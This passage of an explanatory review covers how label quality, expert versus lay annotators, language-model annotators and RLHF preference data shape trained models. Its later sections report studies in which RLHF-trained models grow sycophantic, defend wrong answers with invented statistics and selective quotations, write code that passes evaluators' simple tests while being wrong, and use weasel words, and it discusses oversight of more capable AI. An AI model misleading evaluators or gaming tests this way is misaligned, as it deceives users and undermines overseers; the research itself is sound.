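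Refugees might read the post differently. *Activating the Annotator* uses posts that look like policy concerns or factual claims to most readers but borrow their framing from hostile communities. A refugee who has often heard this sentence just before an insult may recognise that framing, while another may take the post as an ignorant but sincere worry about taxes. If two of three refugees called it hateful, the platform would still have to decide whether two are enough. The same choice determines whether *BiaSWE*'s share of hate speech is 38% or 64%.

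A jury's result depends on how its seats are divided among groups. Suppose refugees would rate the post 1.8 on average on Gordon and colleagues' scale and everyone else would rate it 0.7, and that the platform removes posts rated 1 or more. A jury of twelve with one refugee gives an average of (1 × 1.8 + 11 × 0.7) / 12 = 0.79, so the post stays up. With three refugees the average is 0.98 and the post still stays up, but with four it is 1.07 and the post comes down.

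## Training models on cheap labels and dividing a labelling budget

Most of the labels in these studies become training examples, so they matter mainly for how well the resulting model performs. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between paying for more accurate labels and paying for more examples. Since about 2023, developers have also been able to get labels from language models at a small fraction of a crowdworker's price.

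### What a program learns from wrong labels

Suppose a program is learning to find hospital notes that record a bad reaction to a drug. Such a reaction is recorded in 60% of the notes that contain the word "rash" and 20% of the others. If workers get a fifth of the labels wrong at random, 56% of the "rash" notes are labelled positive (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), compared with 32% of the others. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24, but "rash" still predicts a reaction, and with enough notes the program can measure the smaller gap precisely.

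If workers label each note correctly with probability *q*, random errors multiply every such gap by 2q − 1, and the number of examples needed to find it grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (2q − 1)². Compared with perfect labels, you need about 1.6 times as many examples if the labels are 90% accurate, 2.8 times as many at 80% and 25 times as many at 60%, while at 50% no number of examples is enough.

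Errors that workers share reverse the gap rather than shrink it. If most workers take "positive lymph nodes" for good news, the program is trained on the same wrong label nearly every time the phrase occurs, and adding more notes only reinforces the mistake.

Testing a program on labels from the same workers who labelled its training data won't reveal their consistent errors. Suppose the crowd mislabels every note containing a certain phrase and no others, and the phrase appears in 10% of notes. A program that copies the crowd scores 100% on the crowd's test labels, though it is right on only 90% of notes. A program trained on doctors' labels that is right on every note scores 90%, so a developer choosing by test score would discard the better program.

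In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) trained a program to highlight treatments in the trial abstracts that Nye and colleagues had collected, then tested it against medical experts' labels. Trained on crowd labels for 1,000 random abstracts, the program found 49% of what the experts had marked. It found 54% when trained on crowd labels for all of the roughly 5,000 abstracts, and 63% when trained on expert labels for the same 1,000. Crowdworkers tended to leave treatments out, the program learned to do the same, and five times as much crowd data barely helped. The crowd-trained programs had higher precision (79% and 82%, against 71% for the expert-trained one) because workers seldom marked something that wasn't a treatment.

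### Another label or another item

A developer with money left over can buy more labels for the items already in the dataset or add new items. The better choice depends on what an item costs before anyone labels it. Public web pages are almost free, but the developer may have to pay someone to remove patients' names from a hospital note or to take a photograph.

Suppose the budget is $3,000. An expert label costs $1.50, which is what Yang and colleagues paid per abstract, and is right 95% of the time (q = 0.95). A lay label costs 10 cents and is right 70% of the time (q = 0.70), with purely random errors. The table multiplies the number of items the budget covers by (2q − 1)² to give the equivalent number of perfectly labelled items.

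| Labels per item | Accuracy after voting | Items if free | Worth | Items at $1 each | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 expert | 0.95 | 2,000 | 1,620 | 1,200 | 972 |
| 1 lay | 0.70 | 30,000 | 4,800 | 2,727 | 436 |
| 5 lay | 0.84 | 6,000 | 2,724 | 2,000 | 908 |
| 11 lay | 0.92 | 2,727 | 1,941 | 1,429 | 1,017 |

Buying one lay label each for as many items as possible is the best plan if items are free, but the worst if each item costs a dollar. At that price, eleven lay labels per item are slightly better than one expert label.

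By this measure, a second label is never better than a label on a new item that is free to obtain, but real programs don't always follow this rule. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, on a mushroom dataset. When labels were 60% accurate, adding labels to 100 existing examples improved the trees more than adding new examples did, probably because the trees were fitting the noise. When labels were 80% accurate and there were only 50 examples, adding new examples helped more, because the trees still had a lot to learn from unseen cases.

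They then tried 12 datasets, again with 60% accuracy, with each item costing three times as much as a label. Taking the majority of five labels per item beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

Choosing which items to relabel helps too. Starting from three labels per item, the trees averaged 73.7% accuracy when every item got the same number of extra labels, and 79.5% when the extra labels went to items whose labels were uncertain according to both the votes and a trained model. Relabelling the items with the most divided votes did badly in the long run because it kept choosing the same few. How divided the votes are is a poor measure of uncertainty because it ignores the number of votes. If workers are 60% accurate, the majority in a 600 to 400 split is almost certainly right, but three matching labels are wrong 23% of the time.

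Sheng and colleagues generated all these errors at random, with every item equally hard, but they expected real workers' errors to be correlated. Correlated errors would defeat their method of choosing items, because where most workers make the same mistake, the votes show little disagreement and a program trained on them will also be confident.

The earlier example of a crowd that gets worse as it grows shows how shared errors affect a labelling budget. Workers in that example were right 90% of the time on ordinary items and 30% of the time on the one-fifth of items that needed special knowledge. The next table gives the cost of labelling 2,000 items in the same mix at the rates above.

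| Plan | Cost | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five lay labels on every item | $1,000 | 82.6% |
| One expert label on every item | $3,000 | 95.0% |
| An expert on the 400 special-knowledge items, five lay labels on the rest | $1,400 | 98.3% |
| The same, but only 240 of the expert's 400 items need special knowledge | $1,400 | 91.7% |
| The same, with the expert's 400 items picked at random | $1,400 | 85.1% |

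Sending hard items to experts and the rest to crowdworkers gives better labels than using experts for everything, at less than half the cost, because five crowdworkers together label ordinary items better than one expert does. This requires a way to identify the hard items before paying an expert to read them.

### Sending the hard abstracts to experts

Yang and colleagues used a program to find difficult sentences. They trained it on nine tenths of the crowd's labels and had it label the remaining tenth, repeating this with a different tenth each time until it had labelled every sentence. They counted a sentence as difficult if the workers' labels differed from the program's. They then trained a second program to predict difficulty from the sentence alone. Difficult sentences tended to have complicated structure and a lot of jargon.

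Five people with advanced medical training, hired through the freelance site Upwork, relabelled the treatments in the 1,000 abstracts with the most difficult sentences and in 1,000 abstracts chosen at random. Each abstract went to one expert, and the whole job cost $3,000. The table shows how well a program did after training on different mixtures of labels.

| Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
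|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd only | 82.0 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| Crowd only, difficult sentences given less weight | 74.7 | 63.7 | 68.8 |
| Crowd, with experts on 1,000 random abstracts | 85.1 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Crowd, with experts on the 1,000 hardest | 83.6 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| Crowd, with experts on both sets | 82.2 | 61.9 | 70.6 |

Having experts label the hardest abstracts raised F1 by 5 points for about $1,500, while spending the same amount on random abstracts raised it by 3. Having them label only the 600 hardest abstracts, for about $900, brought F1 to 68.1, nearly as high as with 1,000 random ones.

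The second row weakens the case for paying experts. Yang and colleagues reduced the weight of the most difficult sentences by up to half, and F1 rose by 3.5 points at no labelling cost. This gain was larger than the gain from random expert labels, and only 1.6 points smaller than the gain from spending $1,500 on expert labels for the hardest abstracts. They did not test the two methods together.

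Adding crowd labels to expert ones still improved the program. Trained only on the experts' abstracts, about 1,750 after overlap, it had a precision of 68.6 and a recall of 67.5. The paper gives its F1 as 69.6, but F1 can't exceed the higher of precision and recall. The correct value is about 68, so adding crowd labels for the other abstracts raised F1 by 2.5 points rather than one.

The method can miss treatments that the workers overlooked. The program that measured difficulty had learned from the same workers, so it probably repeated some of their omissions and rated those sentences as easy. Yang and colleagues gave the lowest difficulty score to the 42% of sentences in which neither the workers nor the program had marked a treatment. If both had missed every treatment in a sentence, that sentence would be in this group and would reach an expert only by chance. The random abstracts that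 the experts relabelled could show how often this happened.

### Four sources of labels for restaurant reviews

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four sources of annotations for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simple task, annotators recorded which of five aspects, such as food or service, each sentence gave an opinion on, and whether that opinion was positive, negative, neutral or conflicting. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the aspect.

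Three crowdworkers and three students labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted. The language model, Gemma 3 27B, which developers can run on their own machines, labelled each sentence five times, also with a majority vote. The expert was a doctoral student who revised labels from an earlier project. Donhauser and colleagues then trained four programs per task on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. The table shows the programs' average F1 scores for the simple and the harder task.

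| Source | Agreement within the source | Programs trained on it | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79 / 32 | 82.1 / 57.0 | £0.41 for three labels |
| Students | 63 / 51 | 82.2 / 61.4 | Course credit |
| Language model | 97 / 90 | 81.8 / 62.5 | $0.0025 at most |
| Expert | – | 82.7 / 65.1 | Several hours of revision |

The source of the labels made little difference on the simple task, but on the harder one, models trained on expert labels scored about eight points higher than models trained on crowd labels. Crowdworkers often marked phrases that were too long or split one phrase into single words.

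Agreement between labels was a poor guide to how useful they were for training. The model's repeated labels matched almost perfectly, but programs trained on them did about as well as those trained on the students' labels. The students agreed least on the simple task because two of them had misread the guidelines and labelled every unmentioned aspect as neutral. Agreement was very low in two of the five batches, so probably one of these students worked on each and the others outvoted them. If both had worked on the same batch, their wrong labels would have won the vote. Donhauser and colleagues later added a warning to the crowdworkers' instructions.

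The expert may have done better on the harder task partly because they tended to draw phrase boundaries where the test annotators did. The expert had helped to curate the original dataset and kept 1,333 of its labels, revising 92 and deleting 10. The cost of expert labels is also too low, because it leaves out the work of making the original ones.

The price of labelling with a language model depends on the model. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercial model, would have cost about 36 cents a sentence, close to what crowdworkers cost. They also cannot rule out that some students and crowdworkers used language models themselves.

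### When a language model can replace an annotator

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, had an early version of ChatGPT label four sets of tweets and news articles, for example by topic or stance. On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowdworkers, and it cost less than 0.3 cents a label, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

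A researcher can't tell from an average like that whether a model is good enough for a new task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure for deciding. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. For each person in turn, the researcher checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others, counting ties for both. The model beats the person if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. After correcting for running several tests, the researcher accepts the model if it beats at least half of the people.

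The allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so it is largest where mistakes tend to do the most harm. Suppose the model agrees better with the others on 15 of 100 items, the expert on 22, and they tie on 63. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.78 and the expert's is 0.85. The model does worse, but with an allowance of 0.2 it beats the expert by a statistically significant margin, at least before the correction.

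Calderon and colleagues tested six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Results varied with the question. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten qualities.

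The test also treats the annotators' shared opinion as the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model, by their measure, always gives the majority label, so a model that repeats the annotators' shared errors will do better than one that avoids them. For specialist labels, the annotators in the test therefore have to be specialists.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to crowd data, where different people label different items. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's and compares agreement before and after. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth, so if three people have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, the mixed group must reach 0.56, and if they have 0.90, it must reach 0.89. To pass, a model must stay within that limit in at least 95% of random resamples of the items.

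Omar and colleagues tried 18 models, including some from 2026 such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best instructions. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness or hate speech. One image dataset had independent correct labels, which allowed the researchers to check the results. Of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

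Passing the test means little if the human annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that no test based on human labels can avoid the effects of a bias that people and models share.

There is less evidence on specialist labels. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, using the experts' own guidelines. The best general-purpose model matched the experts on 68.7% of items. The best score was 86.5% on one legal dataset and 47% on another. Asking models to reason step by step usually made them slightly worse.

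When three models discussed the items they disagreed on, their accuracy rose and they ended up agreeing on almost every label, but many of those labels were still wrong. One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answer even when the others were right. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better. Tseng and colleagues also did not ask a second group of experts to label the items, which would have shown how often experts agree with each other. If two lawyers agreed on only 60% of the labels, a score of 47% would be much closer to expert performance than it appears.

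### What is left for crowds

The results on restaurant reviews suggest that crowdworkers are no longer the best choice for most routine labelling. A model run on the researchers' own machine cost less than a hundredth as much as three crowdworkers and produced better training data for the harder task. Where a model passes a replacement test, it is hard to justify paying a crowd to label thousands of items.

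Crowds are still useful for testing a model's labels. At the price Donhauser and colleagues paid, three labels for each of 100 sentences would cost about £41, which is little to spend before relying on a model to label 100,000. Some tasks also still need people. On a dataset about loneliness, human annotators had an alpha of 0.90, and swapping in a model's labels lowered it to 0.61 at best. If researchers want to know how ordinary people react to something, a model's label can only be a prediction of that reaction.

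A crowd also protects a dataset from the biases of a single model, which affect every example if that model does all the labelling. Running the model five times doesn't help because it makes the same mistakes each time. Having people relabel a random sample can reveal these biases, provided the people don't share them and do the labelling themselves.

### What professionals charge

AI developers increasingly pay experts to write problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers. Experts at Mercor, a US company that recruits professionals for AI laboratories, do this with clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report. The report gives their hourly rates in US dollars.

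| Work | Hourly pay | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | $110–250 | Mercor's adverts |
| Finance experts | $60–180 | Mercor's adverts |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor's adverts |
| Average on Mercor | $111 | Mercor's website |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's summary of job-site data |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's summary of job-site data |

At the advertised rates, a judgment that takes a doctor two minutes costs between $3.70 and $8.30, several times the $1.50 that Yang and colleagues paid for a whole abstract. The laboratory also pays the broker. The broker Mercor says it pays experts more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026. If those figures describe the same period, a laboratory pays roughly a third more than the expert receives.

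Workers can also earn less than the advertised pay. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that offered Swedish-speaking data labellers at least 26 euros an hour, while workers described pay as low as 3 euros.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that laboratories want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, but he has an interest in saying so because it could attract more experts. The revenue figures are better evidence of demand, and Bianet, a Turkish news site, describes several competing firms that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists for the same purpose. The pay for simple tasks suggests that developers still buy ordinary labels too, and Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to Dagens PS.

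Professional qualifications don't guarantee careful work. Bianet interviewed a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Popov and colleagues' translation ratings showed that hurried annotators can miss many errors. A laboratory that pays a doctor $200 an hour but allows two minutes for a question that needs ten may get labels little better than a crowd's.

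## Lay preferences as a training signal for expert-level AI answers

A chatbot's answer to a medical question can run to several paragraphs and be partly right, so it can't simply be labelled right or wrong. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better, and train the system to write more answers like the preferred ones. If lay people judge answers to a question that needs a specialist, training also rewards the mistakes that lay people share.

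### From a comparison to a score

This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes its simplest form in four steps:

1. Annotators compare answers that a language model has written to the same question.
2. If several people judged the same answers, developers combine their choices, for example by majority vote.
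3. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score that fits these choices.
4. They adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a judge prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If a share *p* of judges prefers A, the gap between the scores is log(p / (1 − p)).

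Suppose one answer is fluent but wrong, the other is clumsy but right, and 60% of lay judges prefer the wrong one. The log-odds gap is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. With 100 judgments, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.01 to 0.81, and with 10,000 it runs from 0.37 to 0.45. More judges only make the estimate more precise. If developers first reduce the votes to a majority label, the wrong answer wins outright and the gap grows. The reward model also scores answers that nobody has compared, so if fluent answers often win, it will favour fluency on other questions too.

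Training can then turn a modest preference into a near certainty. Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, and β is the strength of this penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(gap / β). If the two answers started equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds become 58 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, so the model gives it 98% of the time. Real training doesn't match this ideal exactly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar shift towards answers that agree uncritically with the user.

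If 60% of judges instead prefer the right answer, the same training produces it 98% of the time, so lay judges can be very useful where their mistakes are random. Where most lay judges prefer the wrong answer, adding specialists can reverse the result. If specialists prefer the right answer 95% of the time, it gets the higher score once they supply about 18% of the comparisons.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that between a sixth and a third of a reward model's training labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal halved. This is close to what random errors would produce, since reversing a quarter of the labels halves the margin between two answers. Reward models are usually tested by how often they pick the same answer as the annotators. But that rate hardly changed, so a developer relying on it would not have noticed the damage.

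### Specialists and lay people judging AI answers

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between two long answers to a question and explain why. They compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Specialists also cited completeness twice as often (12 to 6), while crowdworkers paid more attention to conciseness and specificity. The two groups cited ease of understanding equally often.

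The two groups judged different questions, so the comparison is indirect. The specialists' explanations were also about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. But the difference in length can't explain why crowdworkers mentioned conciseness more often.

The specialists did not always agree with each other either. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.40 for economics to 0.65 for history. In economics and law, they preferred the answer from GPT-3, an early language model, to a popular human answer 90% of the time, though the figure for law comes from one specialist's judgments of ten pairs of answers. The specialists earned $3.25 for a question that took 15 to 30 minutes, or at most $13 an hour, far less than AI laboratories now pay.

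Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had specialists and lay people judge the same answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten dietitians judged the diet answers, and ten clinical psychologists judged the mental health answers. Ten lay users from the crowdwork platform Prolific judged each set, and a third model, GPT-4, judged both.

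| Agreement on which answer was better | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Specialists with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

When Szymanski and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as an expert, its agreement with the specialists rose by four points and its agreement with lay users fell by four. They suggest that GPT-4 agrees more with lay users because its developers tuned it mainly on lay preferences. That is plausible, but it may also be because both prefer detailed answers. GPT-4's explanations often praised detail, while the specialists wanted only as much as a client could use.

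The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.0001) suggests. Every rate of agreement with GPT-4 is a multiple of 4%, as would happen if each group's judgments were combined into one choice on each of 25 questions. If so, the gaps of 16 and 20 points could easily be due to chance. The low p-value seems to come from counting all 250 individual judgments in each group, even though ten people judged each pair.

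Szymanski and colleagues don't report how often lay users agreed with specialists. If each group made one collective choice per question, the table is consistent with agreement anywhere from 44% to 84% on the diet questions. The specialists' comments show what a lay judge might miss. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms, but a worried reader might have preferred that answer.

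In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same AI answers to questions written in the style of patients. The laypeople rated every model favourably and about equally, so their ratings would do little to help a developer choose between models. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. With so few raters, this difference between the two models may be due to chance.

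*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports a larger gap. Experts rated physicians' answers 5.00 for accuracy, style and precision, while patients rated them 2.50 for trust and 2.10 for ease of understanding. The two groups were rating different qualities, so both could be right. The expert scores did not vary, which suggests the experts treated the physicians' answers as the standard.

Lay people and specialists can also agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated AI answers above those of licensed therapists on every quality. The users still preferred to seek help from a human therapist, and the therapists were reluctant to recommend the AI systems for more than general information. People's ratings of an answer may therefore be a poor guide to whether they would rely on its source.

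Specialists agree more with each other when they describe an answer than when they judge its quality. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how much emotional-support answers soothed, reframed or endorsed. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Intraclass correlations for pairs of lay raters were between 0.08 and 0.27. The two statistics usually give similar values, so the difference between experts and lay raters is probably real. But the psychiatrists who rated the quality of mental-health answers for Jafari and colleagues agreed no better than these lay raters.

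### What wins approval

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked annotators to mark errors and rate the answers. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgment of errors. Their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive.

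Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes answers better or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program, which was correct if it passed all the tests. For the reading task, they trained models on two different sources of human judgments. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

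Evaluators then judged whether 250 answers from the original model and 250 from the trained one were correct. The 35 reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
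| Reading, judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. The trained reading models defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

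The evaluators had little chance of catching some of these errors because they had three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read. Even before training, they misjudged the reading answers more than 40% of the time.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they no longer found support for the original claim. In the ICLR Blogposts version, they say they don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code, the table is weak evidence of how strong that incentive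 is.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a separate experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. It also measured four kinds of misleading language: weasel words, empty rhetoric, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. All four became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by about 6.1%, and the other two by about 4%. The ratings measured satisfaction, so the study doesn't show whether specialists would have caught the misleading answers.

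### What an annotator's choice stands for

Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear why an annotator's choice should count, and distinguishes three possible reasons. Annotators may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide because they represent the public. The table gives Coyne's examples.

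| Role of the annotators | Whom to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developers' judgment | People who choose as the developers would | Should the system sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Is it offensive to repeat a song's offensive words? |
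| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system take a stance on a disputed election? |

The choice also affects how a project should check its annotators. In its 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off for choosing annotators. That makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but not if they are meant to represent the public's views.

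Lay annotators are unsuited to judging the dose in any of these roles. They lack the knowledge to provide evidence, and their votes don't determine whether a dose is safe. They could copy the developers' judgment, but only if the developers know the dose. A general instruction to pick the better answer hides this problem because annotators judge dose, tone and clarity in a single choice. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments of each, from different people where necessary.

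Someone must then decide how much each judgment counts, for example whether a clear answer with a small error is better than an accurate one that few patients understand. Coyne replies that a single overall score already contains implicit weights, and that developers have to decide who should choose them.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether annotators have a preference to report. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that rewording a question can change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two public datasets of ratings from 0 to 100.

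In one dataset, an annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the AI system answered "Hello" with a polite greeting. In the other, an annotator gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

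When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests. The remaining annotators gave higher harm ratings, so the annotators they removed had made the requests look less harmful. They have not shown that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look both consistent and strict, which may explain part of the shift.

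They argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among annotators who passed attention checks. They also say that if repeating questions costs too much, repeating a small subset would still help.

Wu secretly swapped participants' preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. People who don't notice such a swap probably had no strong preference, at least about unfamiliar text.

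Stability tests do not detect shared errors, though, because a lay judge who always prefers the fluent wrong answer is still consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about annotators who consistently take "helpful" to mean different things.

### Bringing expertise into the judgment

Specialists can write criteria for a question in advance and leave others to check answers against them. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, a dietitian objected to an answer about diabetes because it didn't warn of the dangers of a ketogenic diet. Few lay judges would notice the omission, but any lay judge could answer the question "Does it warn about the dangers of a ketogenic diet?" A project could use that criterion, written once by the dietitian, to check thousands of answers.

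For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), specialists judged answers to their own questions alongside question-specific criteria. In another part of the study, four computer scientists sorted other people's questions by whether they fell within, near or outside the scientists' own expertise. Sorting them this way is useful because a specialist may be close to a lay judge on a question from a neighbouring field.

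Criteria carry over any disagreement among the people who write them. A list of criteria can also omit something important, and training against it may then produce bad answers that meet every criterion.

Another approach is to split an answer into claims and check each one. A lay judge who can't assess a page of advice may be able to check whether a cited guideline contains a particular sentence. But if a judge is right about each claim 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the judge has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake on an answer with 20 claims.

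Splitting also misses omissions. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a specialist rejected an answer about baldness because it covered only one theory and left out other causes. Every sentence in such an answer could be accurate, so someone who knows the subject still has to check whether anything is missing.

Developers can use outcomes as a training signal when it eventually becomes clear who was right. Program tests provide such outcomes, and patients' later health could too. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose learning from cases in which clinicians reject an AI system's treatment recommendation. Their version of the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the gap between two options' scores by a number that grows with the clinician's skill in that field. If the gap is 1, a clinician with a multiplier of 2 would pick the better option 88% of the time,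 and one with a multiplier of 0.2 would pick it 55% of the time. The model therefore learns more from the skilled clinician's choices.

Singh and colleagues give an example of how an ordinary reward model would go wrong. In it, 35 of 50 primary care doctors reject a recommended heart failure drug because they have never started a patient on it. The ordinary formula scores the recommendation 0.85 below the alternative, since log(15 / 35) ≈ −0.85, and the system stops suggesting a good treatment. Singh and colleagues would instead treat these rejections as information about the doctors' skills and use them to decide who needs support.

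The multiplier alone would not solve the problem, because as long as it is positive, the formula assumes that even the least skilled judge picks the better option at least half the time. That assumption fails for the 35 doctors and for lay judges who prefer a fluent wrong answer 60% of the time. The system has to recognise such cases some other way, for example from patients' blood pressure after 30 days or hospital stays within 90 days. Singh and colleagues work for a company that is developing such a system and have not yet reported results. Outcomes also take time to appear and have many causes, and a chatbot's developer seldom learns what happened to the person who asked.

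Lay judges are still the right people to ask about users' own experience, such as whether they understood an answer or found it cold. The specialists in Xu and colleagues' study cared about ease of understanding as much as the crowdworkers did, but a specialist can only guess what will confuse a patient. Testing understanding directly is better than asking for a rating, because a reader who found an answer perfectly clear may still name the wrong dose when a developer asks what they would take.

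### Lay judges in oversight research

Nobody can yet check a person's verdict on AI work that no human understands. Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves therefore give lay people, or experts with too little time, questions that specialists can answer, and test whether help from an AI system brings their judgements closer to the specialists'. Wen and colleagues list several kinds of help, including splitting up the task, generating tests, having a model criticise the answer and having two models debate it. Annotation studies support part of the comparison between these judges and people supervising a more capable system. They show that judges who lack knowledge can make the same mistake, that adding more judges doesn't correct it and that a fluent answer can hide it. They don't show how people would fare against a system more capable than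 every specialist. Lay annotators often improved because an expert had written a definition, chosen examples or noticed their mistake, and no expert could do this for that system's work. Most of the labelled texts and images also didn't tend to exploit the judges' weaknesses, whereas a model trained on their approval may learn to. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on these kinds of help has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.
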